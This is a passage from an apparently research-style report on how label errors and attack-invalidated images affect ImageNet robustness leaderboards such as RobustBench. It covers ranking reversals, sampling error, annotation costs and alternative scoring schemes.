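Image-text models seem less robust than supervised ones with the original answers, but more robust with the corrected answers. The average changes sign only when Guo combines both halves of the corrections. The human corrections alone raise it by 4.1 points but leave it well below zero. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because an image-text model helped choose the classes that the judges could pick from, which may have favoured models of its kind.

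Guo also kept the original labels when measuring ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Volkov and colleagues found that corrected labels raise the accuracy of image-text models more than that of supervised ones on that test too. Correcting the labels on both tests would therefore raise the predicted scores of the image-text models and probably reduce the improvement in their effective robustness.

### Types of error at different accuracy levels

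A single accuracy score treats all errors alike. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts errors by type and ran it on 962 models. It first removes answers that overlap with the stored class or name another labelled object in the picture. It then looks for milder explanations:

- The model confused two similar classes, such as a French horn and a cornet.
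- It named the closest available class for an object that ImageNet has no class for.
- The picture shows an unusual example of its class.
- The model named something that often appears with the labelled object, such as skis in a picture of a ski mask.

The program counts any error it can't explain in these ways as severe.

Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors under the stored labels. The share of severe errors fell as accuracy rose, so higher-ranked models usually make milder mistakes. Peychev and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy understates progress but is still useful.

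Their result describes a trend across models with very different accuracies, so it is weaker evidence about two models half a point apart. Among models with the same accuracy, those trained on larger datasets made fewer severe errors. The automatic sorting of errors is also approximate. Of 378 errors that a panel of experts had already explained, the program left 62 unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the rest.

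### Why attacked leaderboards are different

None of these studies re-scored predictions under AutoAttack. Their finding that rankings change little may not hold for robust accuracy, because an attack can create new faults that differ from model to model.

Labels that were wrong before the attack are the simpler case, since they belong to the same photographs for every model. Suppose a share *w* of the test images has wrong labels, and model *i* has robust accuracy $r_i$ and matches a share $m_i$ of the wrong labels under attack. Without those images, its score is

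$$\frac{r_i-w\,m_i}{1-w}$$

If model A leads model B on the original labels, correcting them puts A behind only if $w(m_A-m_B)$ is larger than $r_A-r_B$. With 12% wrong labels, a half-point lead disappears if A matches the wrong labels about four percentage points more often than B. A five-point lead would require a difference of more than 40 points, which is unlikely for two similar models. Correcting the labels could therefore reorder models with close scores, but probably not models that are far apart.

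Images that an attack has made invalid are a separate problem because each model has its own set. Consider an invented example with 100 test images. Model A classifies 62 correctly under attack, and 3 of its failures are on invalid images. Model B classifies 60 correctly, and 8 of its failures are on invalid images. Removing each model's invalid images gives

$$\frac{62}{100-3}=63.9\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{60}{100-8}=65.2\%$$

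B now ranks above A. With these scores, B needs just over three more invalid images per 100 than A to overtake it.

It is unknown whether such a difference occurs in practice. According to Bunzel, the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench have an average clean accuracy of 73.12% and an average robust accuracy of 46.69%, so the attack adds an average of about 26 failures per 100 images. It adds about 17 for the top model. If 8 images in 100 had become invalid for a model like that, they would make up almost half of the added failures. The invented example is possible, but it probably exaggerates the effect at 4/255.

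The effect on the ranking also depends on which model's attacks produce more invalid images. If attacks on more robust models more often change what people see, removing the invalid images would usually widen the leader's advantage. The ranking could reverse only if attacks on the lower-scoring model produced more of them. That could happen between models with different training, since Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on a moderately robust network misled people more effectively than attacks on a less robust or more robust one.

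### Comparison with sampling error

Small test sets can make the order of two models uncertain even if every label is right. When both models classify the same *n* photographs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the difference and *q* is the share of images that exactly one of the models gets right. If *q* is 20%, a two-point difference on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.4 points. Neither A's original 2-point lead nor B's 1.3-point lead after correction would then be reliable evidence of which model is better.

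On RobustBench's 5,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, so a two-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Invalid images that differ between models could still reverse that lead, because adding test images reduces sampling error but does not reduce the effect of invalid labels.

### Removing invalid images

The most direct remedy is to remove invalid images from the test, but this requires choosing which models' invalid images to remove. If each model is scored without its own invalid images, as in the example, the models are no longer tested on the same images. A model could then score higher because its hardest images were removed.

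Removing every image that is invalid for at least one model gives all models the same test, but makes the test set smaller. If 7% of the images were invalid for each of 30 models and the invalid sets were unrelated, only 11% of the images would remain. The sets probably overlap, because some photographs are easier to make unrecognisable than others, so more would remain. Each new model could add to the list of invalid images, and the leaderboard's maintainers would then have to re-score all the older models on the reduced set.

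Guo's results for unattacked images show how quickly strict checking can shrink a test. He took images that many of 66 models got wrong and kept only those that both relabellings confirmed as showing the stored class and nothing else. He then compared the rankings of 36 other models before and after:

| Models that had to fail | Images before checking | Images after checking | Kendall's tau | Largest change in rank |
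|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 694 | 0.89 | 5 places |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 444 | 0.85 | 8 places |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 41 | 0.72 | 13 places |

These changes are larger than those from re-scoring ImageNet-Hard, but some must come from the small number of images left. With 41 images, one image changes accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The check also removes photographs with several objects, even when their stored label is correct.

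Checking attacked images also takes human work. ReImageNet already covers the original photographs, so people would need to check only the images that a model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. At the leaderboard's average scores, that is about 1,320 of 5,000 images per model, or nearly 40,000 images for 30 models. With five judgements per image, people would have to make almost 200,000 judgements.

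In Northcutt and colleagues' study, online workers spent about 5 seconds per image, while expert reviewers spent 67 seconds because they looked up unfamiliar classes. At those speeds, 200,000 judgements would take online workers roughly 280 hours and experts roughly 3,700. The online workers were less reliable in that they more often accepted the suggested class when experts thought neither label fitted.

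Checking a random sample of 300 failures per model would take much less work than identifying every invalid image, and it would estimate the share of failures that are invalid to within about 5 percentage points. For a model with 17 attack-made failures per 100 images, that is an error of less than one image per 100. The estimate could show whether two models' invalid shares differ enough that their ranking might change.

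### Accepting several labels

For multi-object images, a benchmark can keep the photograph and accept any class that people found in it. ReImageNet's labels make this possible without new annotation. The main drawback is computing time, because researchers would need to rerun AutoAttack on every model with the new rule.

The new scores would also not be comparable with older ones, because a picture with five accepted labels is easier to classify correctly than a picture with one. The labels describe only the original photograph, so if an attack makes a horse look like a dog, the accepted label is still "horse".

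Volkov and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps one label per image. They cut the photographs into 38,628 larger crops, each containing exactly one annotated object and covering 82% of the original photograph on average. Models lost about 10 to 14 points on these crops compared with the full images, partly because the crops remove some of the surroundings. The order also changed more at the top, where EVA-02 fell from first to third place, behind two image-text models. A benchmark based on these crops would have clearer labels but put less weight on the context that supervised models have learned to use.

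### Smaller budgets and human ceilings

Lowering the perturbation budget below 4/255 should reduce the number of images that an attack makes invalid, but it would not fix labels that were already wrong or incomplete. As the budget approaches zero, robust accuracy approaches clean accuracy, so the test becomes easier and less informative about how models respond to attacks. Models tested at 4/255 would need re-testing, and a high score would support a weaker claim about security. These are substantial drawbacks to accept when nobody has measured how many images become invalid at 4/255.

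Reporting human accuracy next to the models' scores leaves the benchmark unchanged and shows how much improvement is still possible. In the CIFAR-10 study, removing invalid images raised the model's score and the estimated human score by almost the same amount, so the gap between them was a better guide than either score alone. But human accuracy depends on the attacked images, which differ for each model. An ImageNet leaderboard could limit the work by measuring human accuracy only for a few leading models and only on object classes, which trained people rarely confuse. Human accuracy measures how readable the images are and doesn't change the models' scores, so reporting it would not correct their ranking.
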